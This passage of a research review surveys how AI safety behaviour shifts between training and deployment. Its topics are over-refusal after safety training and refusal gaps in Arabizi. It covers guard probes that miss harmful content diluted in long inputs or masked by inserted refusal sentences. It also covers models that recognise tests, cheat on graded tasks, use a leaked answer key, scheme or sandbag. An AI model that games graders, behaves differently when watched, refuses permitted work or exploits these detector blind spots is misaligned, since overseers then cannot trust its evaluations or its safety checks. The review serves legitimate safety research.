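This result mainly assumes that reasoning about the grader raises scores on average and that it transfers between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The essay offers it as a hypothesis that still needs testing on language models. One commenter points out that arithmetic probably transfers well too and is not reward-seeking, so varied training could also favour harmless general skills. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several motives related to reward-seeking that training could select, and a test for reward-seeking alone might miss some of them.

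### When the training environment changes the result

Safety training before RL might protect a model from learning harmful strategies. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) tested this in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* by training 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters with RL on simulated users. Half of the users gave high ratings to answers that pleased them in the short term, even if the advice was harmful, while the other half gave feedback closer to their real interests. The researchers then measured how much more harmful each model's answers were for the first group than for the second.

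| Training environment | How the model could recognize the first group | Correlation of harm gap with model size |
|---|---|---|
| Life coaching | Prompt describes the user as easily persuaded | −0.84 |
| General advice | Style of the user's message | +0.81 |
| Political questions | Style of the user's message | +0.72 |

Larger models did less harm than smaller ones as life coaches but more in the other two environments. Controlled changes to the environments showed that the reversal came from features such as the model's assigned role and whether it had to infer who was easy to please. Larger models are probably better at inferring this.

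The effect of model size reversed, although the paper's title suggests that something else did. This is only indirect evidence about safety training, since large and small models differ in many other ways, and the correlations come from 11 models.

Existing safety benchmarks were mostly poor predictors of the harm. For example, resistance to jailbreaks correlated only weakly with the harm gap (between −0.09 and +0.21). The clearest exception was a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In the general advice environment, models that scored better on this test before training had smaller harm gaps afterwards (a correlation of −0.87).

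### Refusals that are quick to learn and easy to overwrite

A refusal can be a shortcut. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that over 20% of two chat models' responses to harmful prompts began with the same five words, while the most common opening for ordinary prompts appeared in only about 1% of responses. Half of one model's responses to harmful prompts began with "I cannot provide information".

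The researchers then trained models to answer harmful prompts with a fixed refusal, a fixed sentence about something unrelated, or a response explaining the problem with that particular prompt. Within about 100 training steps, the models reproduced both fixed sentences almost perfectly, even on harmful prompts they had not trained on. So a model can learn to refuse in much the same way as it learns to repeat an arbitrary sentence.

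The tailored responses scored much lower on this test, but the comparison is partly unfair because the score measured overlap with a target text, and there are many good ways to explain why a request is harmful. Zhang and colleagues also measured the gradient for each kind of answer, which avoids this problem. The gradient determines how strongly a training step changes the model's parameters. Its size was 59 for the fixed refusal, 54 for an arbitrary sentence and 7 for tailored responses, which suggests that the tailored responses were closer to what the model would already write. This measurement used only four prompts.

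Zhang and colleagues tested how well safety training lasts by training models on safe responses, then on ordinary data, and evaluating them on AdvBench. The table shows the share of answers rated 3 or higher on a harm scale from 1 to 5.

| Safety data | Tailored responses, before further training | Tailored responses, after | Eight other kinds of target, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Answer | 29% | 59% | 59–76% |
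| SorryBench | 11% | 70% | 73–87% |
| BeaverTails | 35% | 61% | 69–88% |

Tailored responses had the lowest rate of harmful answers after further training in all three cases, although in the first their lead over a variant of the same method was negligible. But they only slowed the loss of safety. On SorryBench, harmful answers still rose from 11% to 70%, even though the further training used harmless data. A company that adapts a model to its own business therefore needs to repeat the safety tests afterwards.

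### Standard Arabic and Arabizi

A change of language can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests, increase over-refusal, or do both.

In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) trained five models on refusals and helpful answers. The harmful requests in the training data were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. They selected a version of each model that refused about 90% or more of harmful prompts in a test mainly in Standard Arabic. They then tested these versions on Arabizi, Arabic written in Latin letters.

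| Model | Harmful refused, Standard Arabic | Harmful refused, Arabizi | Harmless refused, Standard Arabic | Harmless refused, Arabizi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 92.3% | 74.8% | 16.5% | 43.3% |
| Fanar | 90.0% | 53.3% | 14.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama | 92.8% | 88.6% | 22.0% | 57.1% |
| Qwen 3B | 92.8% | 34.8% | 22.6% | 19.6% |
| Qwen 7B | 92.4% | 43.3% | 18.6% | 11.2% |

In Arabizi, Llama refused the largest share of harmful prompts, but it also refused more than half of the harmless ones. Fanar refused far fewer harmful prompts but was better at telling the two kinds apart, with a gap of 51 percentage points between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts, compared with 32 for Llama.

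The training carried over in part, raising refusal of harmful Arabizi prompts by 5 to 13 points for every model. The difference between the scripts is harder to measure, because the two tests use different prompts and the Arabizi ones are synthetic. However, before this training, Zbib and colleagues had compared the models on the same prompts in several forms of Arabic. Both Qwen models and Fanar refused fewer harmful prompts in Arabizi than in Standard Arabic, while refusal generally fell less in the Egyptian and Levantine dialects. The automatic judge of refusals was also less reliable on Arabizi, where it was right 77.5% of the time.

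A response that does not refuse a harmful prompt is not necessarily harmful. When people read 44 such responses, they classed 25 as harmful. The other 19 were confused, were partial refusals, or steered the user towards something safe.

### From chats to agent tasks

Safety training on chats may not cover agent tasks, in which a model takes actions as well as giving answers. Eshuijs and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which models that learned to cheat on realistic training tasks became misaligned more generally. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts then produced good behaviour in chat-like tests, but the misalignment persisted in agent tasks, so a developer who tested only chats would have missed it.

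One remedy that worked was more varied safety training. Another was telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, so that it did not learn to treat cheating as part of a wider pattern of bad behaviour. Højmark and colleagues caution that the second remedy can still lead to unwanted behaviour in new settings.

A model's misbehavior can also depend more on whether a task looks graded than on the task's subject. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* summarizes an Anthropic experiment from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on flawed tasks that encouraged cheating. The model cheated on other graded tasks, but on safety tests that did not involve hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the regular model and still refused, for example, to help with a terrorist plot. That changed when the researchers told it that it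 would be graded and made a grader clearly visible. This is a different problem from a model behaving well only when it recognizes a test.

### Safety training that carried over

Good behaviour can also spread beyond its training setting. In June 2026, OpenAI researchers reported on a model trained by RL on realistic conversations designed to test traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, these conversations were only a small share of the RL data, but the model improved on 44 of 53 separate benchmarks, which covered areas such as deception, sycophancy and cheating.

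The most direct evidence comes from leaving whole subjects out of training. Training only on health conversations improved results on tests unrelated to health, and training without any health or science data improved results on health tests. The trained model was also harder to corrupt with hostile prompts or harmful fine-tuning. Results improved on 44 of the 53 benchmarks, compared with about 27 if each had an even chance of going up or down. This is a strong result, although related benchmarks tend to move together and the count does not measure the size of the gains.

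Unlike fixed-refusal training, OpenAI's method rewarded broad traits instead of a set phrase, used realistic situations from many fields, and mixed them into the model's regular RL. The study does not show which of these differences was responsible.

A fall in harmful answers is weaker evidence that safety training carries over to new settings if the model has started to refuse harmless requests too. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. Its average rate of unsafe answers on three general safety benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, although it had been trained only on political requests. But its refusal rate on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, rose from 2% to 74%. Zbib and colleagues found a similar rise in refusals when they trained their five models on refusals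 alone. Three models were refusing over 80% of harmless prompts within 10 training steps, and the other two within 30.

A model can give few unsafe answers without resorting to blanket refusal. López-Ávila and colleagues cite an earlier method, ThinkSafe, which trained the same model on a broad range of harmful requests. The resulting model averaged 5.6% unsafe answers on the same three benchmarks and refused only 1.2% of the XSTest prompts. ThinkSafe's training requests covered more of the harms in the benchmarks, so the shift between training and testing was smaller than the one from politics to everything else.

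The choice of harmless examples also matters. When López-Ávila and colleagues took the helpful answers in the training data from the model itself instead of an outside source, needless refusals on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%. They also wrote pairs of prompts on the same topic, one harmful and one acceptable, and trained the model to treat them differently. On new pairs, refusal of the acceptable prompts fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusal of the harmful ones fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. At these rates, if 100 of 10,000 such requests were harmful, the model would make about 2,850 fewer needless refusals and fail to refuse four more harmful requests.

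## Safety detectors on long and multi-turn inputs

If a model fails to refuse a harmful request, a separate detector may still catch it. Developers usually train these detectors on short texts, but users can paste in whole code repositories or continue a conversation for many turns. Fomin's detector lost accuracy on prompts from unfamiliar datasets, and a change in length can reduce accuracy much more.

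In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their results informed the detectors that Google has since added to Gemini. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and a few conversations, then tested them on much longer inputs. They made the harmless long inputs, which averaged over 900,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes), by combining an ordinary coding request with code from related repositories. They built the harmful ones in a similar way.

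### From activations to one score

A language model computes a list of activations for every token. Because the model needs these numbers anyway, a probe that uses them adds very little cost. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, which gives one score per token. It then averages the scores s over the n tokens of the input:

score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

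If the result is above a threshold, the system treats the input as harmful.

Suppose each harmful token scores 10, each harmless token scores −1, and the threshold is 2. A prompt with 50 harmful and 50 harmless tokens has an average of 4.5, so the probe flags it. In an input of 900,000 tokens, the same 50 harmful tokens are only one in 18,000, and the average is

(50 × 10 − 899,950) / 900,000 = −0.9994.

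An input with no harmful tokens would score −1. Lowering the threshold would not help, because the scores of harmless inputs almost certainly differ by much more than 0.0006.

An attention probe instead uses a weighted average and learns which tokens to weight more heavily. This reduces dilution but does not remove it. If each harmful token has 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one, the 50 harmful tokens have 99.9% of the total weight in the short prompt but only 5.3% in the long input, which scores −0.42. For the long input to reach the threshold, each harmful token would need about 6,750 times the weight of a harmless one. Training on short prompts does little to push a probe toward such extreme weights, since much smaller ones already work there.

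In the Gemini tests, the averaged linear probe missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones. The attention probe missed 9.98% of short attacks and 87.88% of long ones.

Dilution also affects guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) padded harmful passages with harmless Wikipedia text. The guard models caught an average of 76% of harmful texts at about 250 words but only 25% at about 32,000. The models varied widely, with one falling only from 84% to 69%. When the researchers padded with copies of the harmful passage instead, the average fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the loss came from dilution rather than length itself. Padding with real chatbot conversations also caused large losses, so the problem is not specific to encyclopedia text.

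### Maximums, windows and longer training data

One remedy is to use the highest token score instead of the average. In the example, the maximum is 10 no matter how much harmless code surrounds the harmful passage. Kramár and colleagues' version, MultiMax, has several scorers, called heads, and adds up the highest score from each.

The disadvantage is that every extra token is another chance for a false alarm. If each harmless token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a harmless 100-token prompt has a 0.01% chance of setting off the alarm, and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance. *TRACE* (2026), a study of detectors that check a response as the model writes it, found a similar pattern on one of its two datasets, where most false alarms came from the longest fifth of safe responses.

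Rolling windows are a compromise in which the probe averages the scores within each group of 10 neighbouring tokens and uses the highest average. With equal weights, a single harmless token that scores 10 among nine that score −1 gives a window average of 0.1, below the threshold of 2. A 50-token harmful passage fills whole windows, so it still scores 10. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar average in Anthropic's probes to keep one misleading token from flagging an entire exchange. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) found that keywords still caused false alarms on harmless exchanges despite the windows, and added a training penalty for scores that vary too much between windows.

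Developers can also train the probe on long inputs. This worked well for the attention probe but made training 22 times as expensive, partly because the activations did not fit in the chips' memory.

The table compares the main designs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers prompted to classify the same inputs.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
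|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, trained on long inputs | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 1.17% |
| MultiMax, 10 heads | 15.31% | 0.4% | 30.50% | 7.76% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 20.85% | 82.14% |
| Rolling windows (selected probe) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 0.7% |

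The 20-head version of MultiMax caught every long attack, but it flagged 82% of harmless long inputs, compared with only 1.12% of harmless short ones. A developer who tested it only on short prompts would not have seen the problem. The researchers selected the rolling-window probe for further experiments. On long inputs, it did nearly as well as the attention probe trained on them, without requiring that extra training.

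AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite programs repeatedly, searched through about 2,500 probe designs and also arrived at taking a maximum. Its final design missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of harmless long inputs. However, the search used some long inputs to compare designs, so this result is weaker evidence that a probe can handle a length its developers never considered.

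Chen and colleagues tested a way to improve guard models' performance on long texts without retraining. They split each text into segments, checked each segment, and flagged the whole text if any segment was flagged as unsafe. They chose the segment length according to the length of the text. On their main benchmark, this raised the average F1 score across six guard models from 65 to 82. Models that already handled long texts well gained almost nothing.

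Checking segments takes more computation and has the same weakness as taking a maximum. A text of 32,768 words has 64 segments of 512 words. If the guard model wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments, and its errors are independent, it will flag 47% of harmless texts of that length. Splitting a text can also separate sentences that are harmful only in combination.

### Why multi-turn attacks remain difficult

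The selected probe missed 3.03% of long attacks but 26.25% of multi-turn ones. The long attacks contain an explicit request somewhere in a large amount of code, so looking for the highest-scoring passage works well. The multi-turn attacks start with harmless or ambiguous security questions and become malicious over several turns. The same method may miss them because there may be no single passage that reveals the attack.

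A shortage of multi-turn examples probably contributed, since the paper's breakdown of the training data lists only 41 multi-turn attacks among 3,175 examples. A probe with more training data might learn to detect the escalation, because a language model's activations for a late turn also carry information about earlier turns. Kramár and colleagues did not test whether more data would help.

Two other probes missed far fewer multi-turn attacks (2.70% and 5.41%), but they flagged 70% and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The selected probe flagged 11% of these harmless conversations and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 20%, so some of Flash's advantage on multi-turn attacks came from flagging conversations more readily. All the multi-turn test conversations were synthetic, and real ones may be easier or harder to classify.

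Few other studies fill this gap. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) tested probes for malicious inputs only on datasets left out of training. The tests did not include multi-turn conversations or records of tool use, although the probes are intended for monitoring agents.

None of these methods solves the problem of inputs deliberately designed to evade a detector, and the figures for ordinary long and multi-turn inputs provide little evidence of how well detectors handle such inputs.

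### Choosing a threshold

Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimized a weighted average of the error rates on validation data:

loss = Σ (weight × error rate) / Σ weights

Missed attacks had a weight of 5, false alarms on harmless security questions 2, and false alarms on ordinary traffic 50. The last weight is so high because almost all real traffic is harmless.

For example, suppose one threshold flags 0.5% of ordinary traffic and misses 10% of attacks, while a higher one flags 0.2% and misses 14%. With a weight of 50 on false alarms and 5 on missed attacks, the weighted errors total 75 for the lower threshold and 80 for the higher one, so the lower one is better. If missed attacks had a weight of 1, the totals would be 35 and 24, and the higher threshold would be better. The researchers originally used a weight of 1 but raised it because the probes missed too many attacks.

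The validation data contained only short inputs, so the threshold may be too low for long ones even if the detector still ranks attacks above harmless inputs. This seems to explain much of the 82% false-alarm rate. With the original weights, which led to fewer alarms, the same 20-head design flagged 23% of harmless long inputs instead of 82% and missed 0.87% of long attacks instead of none. A higher threshold therefore removed most of the false alarms and missed few long attacks. The comparison is not exact, because the weights also affected which training run the researchers kept.

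Changing the threshold helps less if the shift also makes the detector worse at scoring harmful requests above legitimate ones. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested probes from five language models on 70 pairs of requests, each with one harmful and one legitimate request on the same topic. For instance, a request to deploy malware and a request to analyse it after an attack share much of their vocabulary. The harmful request scored higher in 83% to 93% of pairs. But with thresholds set on the original data, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests and blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones.

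Both results are possible because scores also vary by topic. Suppose the harmful request scores 5 and the legitimate one 4 on one topic, and they score 9 and 8 on another. The harmful request scores higher in each pair, but no single threshold separates the harmful requests from the legitimate ones. The AUC across all requests fell from at least 0.996 to between 0.70 and 0.86. Even with new thresholds chosen on similar pairs, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate was 23% to 33%.

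Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, likewise found that a probe for rule violations still ranked cases better than chance on unfamiliar datasets, with an average AUC of 0.728. But a threshold carried over from other datasets produced false-alarm rates of 77% to 94%. The threshold is only part of the problem, because with such a weak ranking, any threshold that caught most violations would also cause many false alarms.

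Developers with labelled examples of long inputs can set a separate threshold for them, but a strict limit on false alarms can still make detectors miss many attacks. When Tehabsim and colleagues allowed about 1% false alarms instead of 5%, no detector based on a model's internal signals caught more than 42% of attacks on average across the 12 types.

### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

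A language model is often a better classifier than a probe but is expensive to run on every input. Two-stage detection uses the probe for clear cases and the language model for unclear ones. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. Their system accepts inputs below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Sending about 8% of inputs to Flash gave the lowest overall error, below that of either the probe or Flash alone. An appendix to the paper gives the share as about 3%. A setting that used Flash less also had a lower error than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost.

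These advantages are uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap in most settings. The intervals also measure different things, since those for probes show how much the result depends on which of 100 training runs the researchers keep, while those for Flash reflect only the limited number of test cases. The researchers also used the test data to find the best share to send to Flash, which makes the result slightly optimistic.

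The individual error rates may rest on few cases too. Nearly all the miss rates for long attacks are multiples of 1/231, which suggests that the test used 231 attacks, although an appendix lists 1,718. With 231 attacks, the selected probe missed seven and Flash missed 14, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference between the miss rates of 3% for long attacks and 26% for multi-turn attacks is too large to be due to chance.

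The first stage of Anthropic's system sends every suspicious exchange to a stronger classifier instead of blocking it, so it can be very sensitive without causing many refusals. In an early version, about 10% of traffic went to the second stage. Cunningham and colleagues later used a probe as the first stage and a combination of a probe and a language model as the second. In a trial on real traffic, this system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an earlier generation of the defence. The lower rate means fewer interruptions for users, but it does not show how many harmful exchanges the system missed.

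A second stage can only correct cases that reach it. In the earlier example, the averaged probe gave the long harmful input a score of −0.9994, almost the same score as a completely harmless input, so the system would accept both without sending either to the language model. The choice of language model also matters, since Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a cheaper model, missed 55% of long attacks.

A shift can also make a detector's confidence misleading. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested models that estimate whether a guard model's decision is correct. On unfamiliar datasets, these models still ranked decisions well, but even the best model's confidence differed from the actual accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average. A rule such as "send every case with less than 90% confidence to the second stage" may therefore send far too many or too few cases after a shift.

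### Refusal wording as a shortcut

Guard models that check responses can also fail when a response declines one part of a request and then gives harmful help with another. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined WildGuardMix, a public training set for guard models. Of its 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, 10,651 are refusals, and all of these are labelled "unharmful". A guard model can therefore do well in training by treating refusal wording as a sign of safety, and then miss the harmful part of a mixed response in use.

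To test for this shortcut, the researchers added a short refusal sentence to harmful responses and left the rest unchanged. They tried three refusal sentences and three control sentences that contained no refusal. The table shows how often at least one sentence of each kind, placed at the start of the response, changed the verdict from harmful to harmless.

| Guard model | Training data | Refusal sentences | Control sentences |
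|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Based on Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The percentages are shares of all 282 harmful responses in the test. WildGuard-7B initially caught only 67% of them, so the refusal sentences reversed more than half of its correct detections.

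The differences between models are consistent with differences in their training data. In GR-Train, as in WildGuardMix, almost all refusals are labeled harmless. Aegis2 includes 5,200 added safe responses that do something other than refuse, such as explaining a danger or suggesting an alternative, so refusal wording is a less reliable clue to the label. The guard models also differ in other ways, so retraining one of them on each kind of data would be a more direct test. The shortcut also appeared in Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose training data is unpublished. Smaller versions of a model were generally more vulnerable than larger ones.

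Refusal sentences changed 18% of the smaller Llama Guard 3 model's verdicts when placed at the start of a response and 24% when placed at the end. A guard model can therefore misclassify a long response because of one sentence, even if it processes the whole response.

Feng and colleagues reduced the problem by switching off the internal components most closely linked to the shortcut, which were 0.7% to 8.6% of the components in each model. Across seven guard models, the average share of verdicts changed by a refusal sentence at the start fell from 16.39% to 3.44%, with little change in F1 on unaltered responses. The rate for GuardReasoner-1B was still 11.7% afterward.

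## Models that can tell a test from real use

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. It creates a distribution shift because a model may handle two inputs differently if one looks like a test, even when both pose the same task in the same language and at the same length. This differs from a shift in input length, since a long file can hide a harmful request from a detector whether a tester or a customer sent it.

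If a model is more careful in tests than in real use, the measured failure rates are too low, and re-weighting the test to match the mix of cases in use does not correct them.

### Recognition, reasoning and behaviour

Researchers study four things that are easy to confuse:

- whether a model can tell a test from real use when someone asks it to
- whether its written reasoning mentions, without prompting, that it may be in a test
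- whether it reasons about how graders or overseers will judge it, which OpenAI calls metagaming
- whether it acts differently in a test than it would on the same task in real use

A model that recognized every test would still give accurate results if it acted the same way everywhere, because only a difference in behaviour biases a result directly. Metagaming, in which a model thinks about its graders, is a stronger warning sign than recognition because it can come from reward-seeking, but a model can also think about its graders and then ignore them.

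A model can also behave differently between settings without recognising which one it is in. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which sycophancy scores differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the user's message was phrased as a question.

In June 2026, Williams and colleagues reported how often OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed signs of believing it was being tested. They measured this in real ChatGPT traffic, in replayed traffic (real conversations in which the model writes a new reply) and in traditional tests. They gave each full transcript to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether the transcript came from real use or a test. Other copies checked the model's written reasoning.

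| Source of transcripts | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
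| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (question answering) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

The study's alignment tests check whether a model secretly pursues aims its developers do not want (scheming) or cheats to get a high score (reward hacking). The tests in the last four rows measure ability.

The pooled figures for scheming depend heavily on one of the 15 tests, "Sabotage safety eval", whose subject is itself a safety evaluation. That test supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 samples, and 96% of those contained metagaming. In the other 14 tests combined, about 11% of samples contained metagaming and about 2% contained stated awareness. Both rates are still around 100 times those in real traffic.

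Recognition and reasoning also differed widely in three of those 14 tests. GPT-5.2 never reasoned about its graders in them, although the detector labelled almost every transcript a test.

#### What gives a test away

The detector's reasoning suggests that it relied mostly on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called solution.py. Most of its false alarms in real traffic came from users informally trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

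*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes between clues in the task and clues in the environment that can lead a model to identify a test. If real users send the same exam questions as often as testers do, the model will be equally likely to identify them as a test in both settings, and the test can still represent real use. A clue in the environment, such as a company email account with no old messages, would be missing from real use and could bias the result.

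The real conversations behind the GPT-5.2 figures came from ChatGPT and excluded Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, while several of the tests were coding tasks. Some of the detector's success may therefore come from telling programming apart from chat. The detector also had the whole transcript, while a model in the middle of a task has only the transcript so far.

#### Signs that never reach the page

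Models probably recognize tests more often than their written reasoning shows. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activations of six open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found that all six distinguished evaluation from deployment at some layer. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite an Anthropic study that translated a model's activations into text. It found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, in 16% of a test of destructive coding, and in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

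Finding that a model's activations distinguish tests from real use does not show that the model uses this distinction. Activations also encode the language of a prompt and whether it contains numbers, and much of that information may not affect the decision a safety test is meant to measure.

### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose measuring the difference in behaviour itself. Let P_T be how often a model shows some behaviour when a set of tasks comes in test-like contexts, and P_D how often it does so when the same tasks come in contexts like ordinary use. The Evaluation Differential is

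ED = P_T − P_D.

In their example, a model schemes in 5% of test cases and 25% of cases in real use, so ED is −20 percentage points. If the developer had promised a rate of at most 10%, the model would pass the test but exceed that limit after release.

To compare different behaviours, they divide by the typical spread of the scores:

nED = ED / (σ + ε), where σ = √((σ_T² + σ_D²) / 2).

σ_T and σ_D are the standard deviations of the scores in the two contexts, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For a behaviour that either happens or does not, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 at 5% and 0.1875 at 25%. Their average is 0.1175, σ is 0.34, and nED is about −0.58. By the usual convention for such effect sizes, that is a medium difference.

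The normalized form can make a rare harm look unimportant. If a model misbehaves in 0.1% of tests and 1% of real cases, a tenfold difference, nED is only about −0.12, which is smaller in magnitude than the usual threshold for a small effect. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend reporting both forms and treating the raw difference as the main figure for policy.

An average score cannot show the differential, however many cases it includes. Suppose half the cases look like tests and half look like real use. One model refuses harmful requests in every test-like case and in none of the others, while a second model refuses half the harmful requests in each group. Both refuse 50% of requests overall, but ED is 100 points for the first and zero for the second. An ordinary benchmark is even less suited to measuring ED, since all of its cases may look like tests.

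How much a differential between test and real-use behavior matters depends on the claim. One success proves that a model can write working malware, so that claim holds regardless of the differential. A claim that the model misbehaves in 5% of cases becomes doubtful for real use, and a claim that the rate is below 10% may be false, as in the scheming example. Vishwarupe and colleagues classify the claim as undetermined if nobody can build a convincing set of real-use contexts.

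The differential is hard to measure properly. The tasks have to match, or a difference in difficulty will look like a difference in honesty. The grader also has to apply the same standard in both contexts.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

The most direct experiments change whether a model believes it is being tested while keeping the task the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two recent Anthropic models on a task that offered a tempting shortcut, with and without the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Adding the line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

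This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. It shows that adding an explicit statement to the task changed Fable 5.2's behaviour. Neither figure estimates how often the model cheats in real use, because the task may still have looked like a test without that statement.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a joint project with Apollo Research, reports that training against scheming cut o3's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI warned that the models' growing ability to recognize tests might have distorted this result. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, covert actions in the same project became more common when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being in a test, and less common when they introduced it. At least part of the improvement therefore depended on the models recognizing the test, and may not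 carry over to real use.

A third kind of intervention changes the model's activations. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, as quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, reports that inhibiting one internal representation of being in a test moderately increased misaligned behaviour and made the model mention tests less often. Inhibiting other representations of this kind, or random directions, had much smaller effects. The control with random directions makes it less likely that the model misbehaved simply because the researchers had disturbed its activations.

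#### Tests can also make a model look worse

In the closest comparison with real use, models behaved worse in the test, although the experiments above all fit the common worry that models behave better when they recognize one. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November 2026 study in which OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared a test of whether six models respect warnings with similar situations in Codex logs. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

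In their reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Their success seems to have depended more on what they thought the test measured than on whether they recognized it as a test. Attempts that correctly guessed the aim succeeded 61.3% of the time. Attempts that assumed the opposite, that the test measured resistance to malicious instructions planted in the material, succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because a model that believes a warning is a planted trick has a reason to ignore it.

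The guesses were not assigned at random, so a clearer warning might have led to both a correct guess and a better response. The test cases also matched real ones only approximately. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* also reports that models with better test scores tended to do better in production, so the test could still help compare models even though it misjudged their rates.

Other work supports the idea that a model's behavior depends on what it thinks a test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B, an open model, was 24 to 46 points more likely to comply with requests when it treated them in its reasoning as a test of ability than when it treated them as a test of safety. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* rewrote test-like prompts to resemble real use and found that models became more honest and less deceptive, although the rewrites may also have changed the prompts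 in other ways.

Awareness of being tested can also distort measures of ability. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe a case from March 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6 inferred that its questions came from BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research, then found the answer key and used it. Its score on those questions therefore overstated its research skill. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report raises this possibility, and that the company thinks its models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe.

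The evidence that models can recognise tests is therefore much broader than the evidence that this recognition changes their behaviour. The interventions show that awareness can change a result, sometimes by tens of points. The effect was large for Fable 5.2, small for Fable 5.1 and in the opposite direction for the models in the Codex comparison, so a developer cannot use these findings to correct the results of a new test. Vishwarupe and colleagues examined three well-documented incidents and found no matched measurement of behaviour in real use for any of them.

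Counting how often a model mentions tests is not a reliable way to tell whether it behaves differently when tested. *Eval-related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, an independent researcher's preliminary study of 32,000 runs on six models, found that prompt framing predicted changes in refusal better than test awareness in the models' written reasoning did. Even so, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test too often.

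### The safe-to-dangerous shift

Most of the clues so far are accidents of test design that a careful developer could remove. *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift* restates an argument that one difference will always remain:

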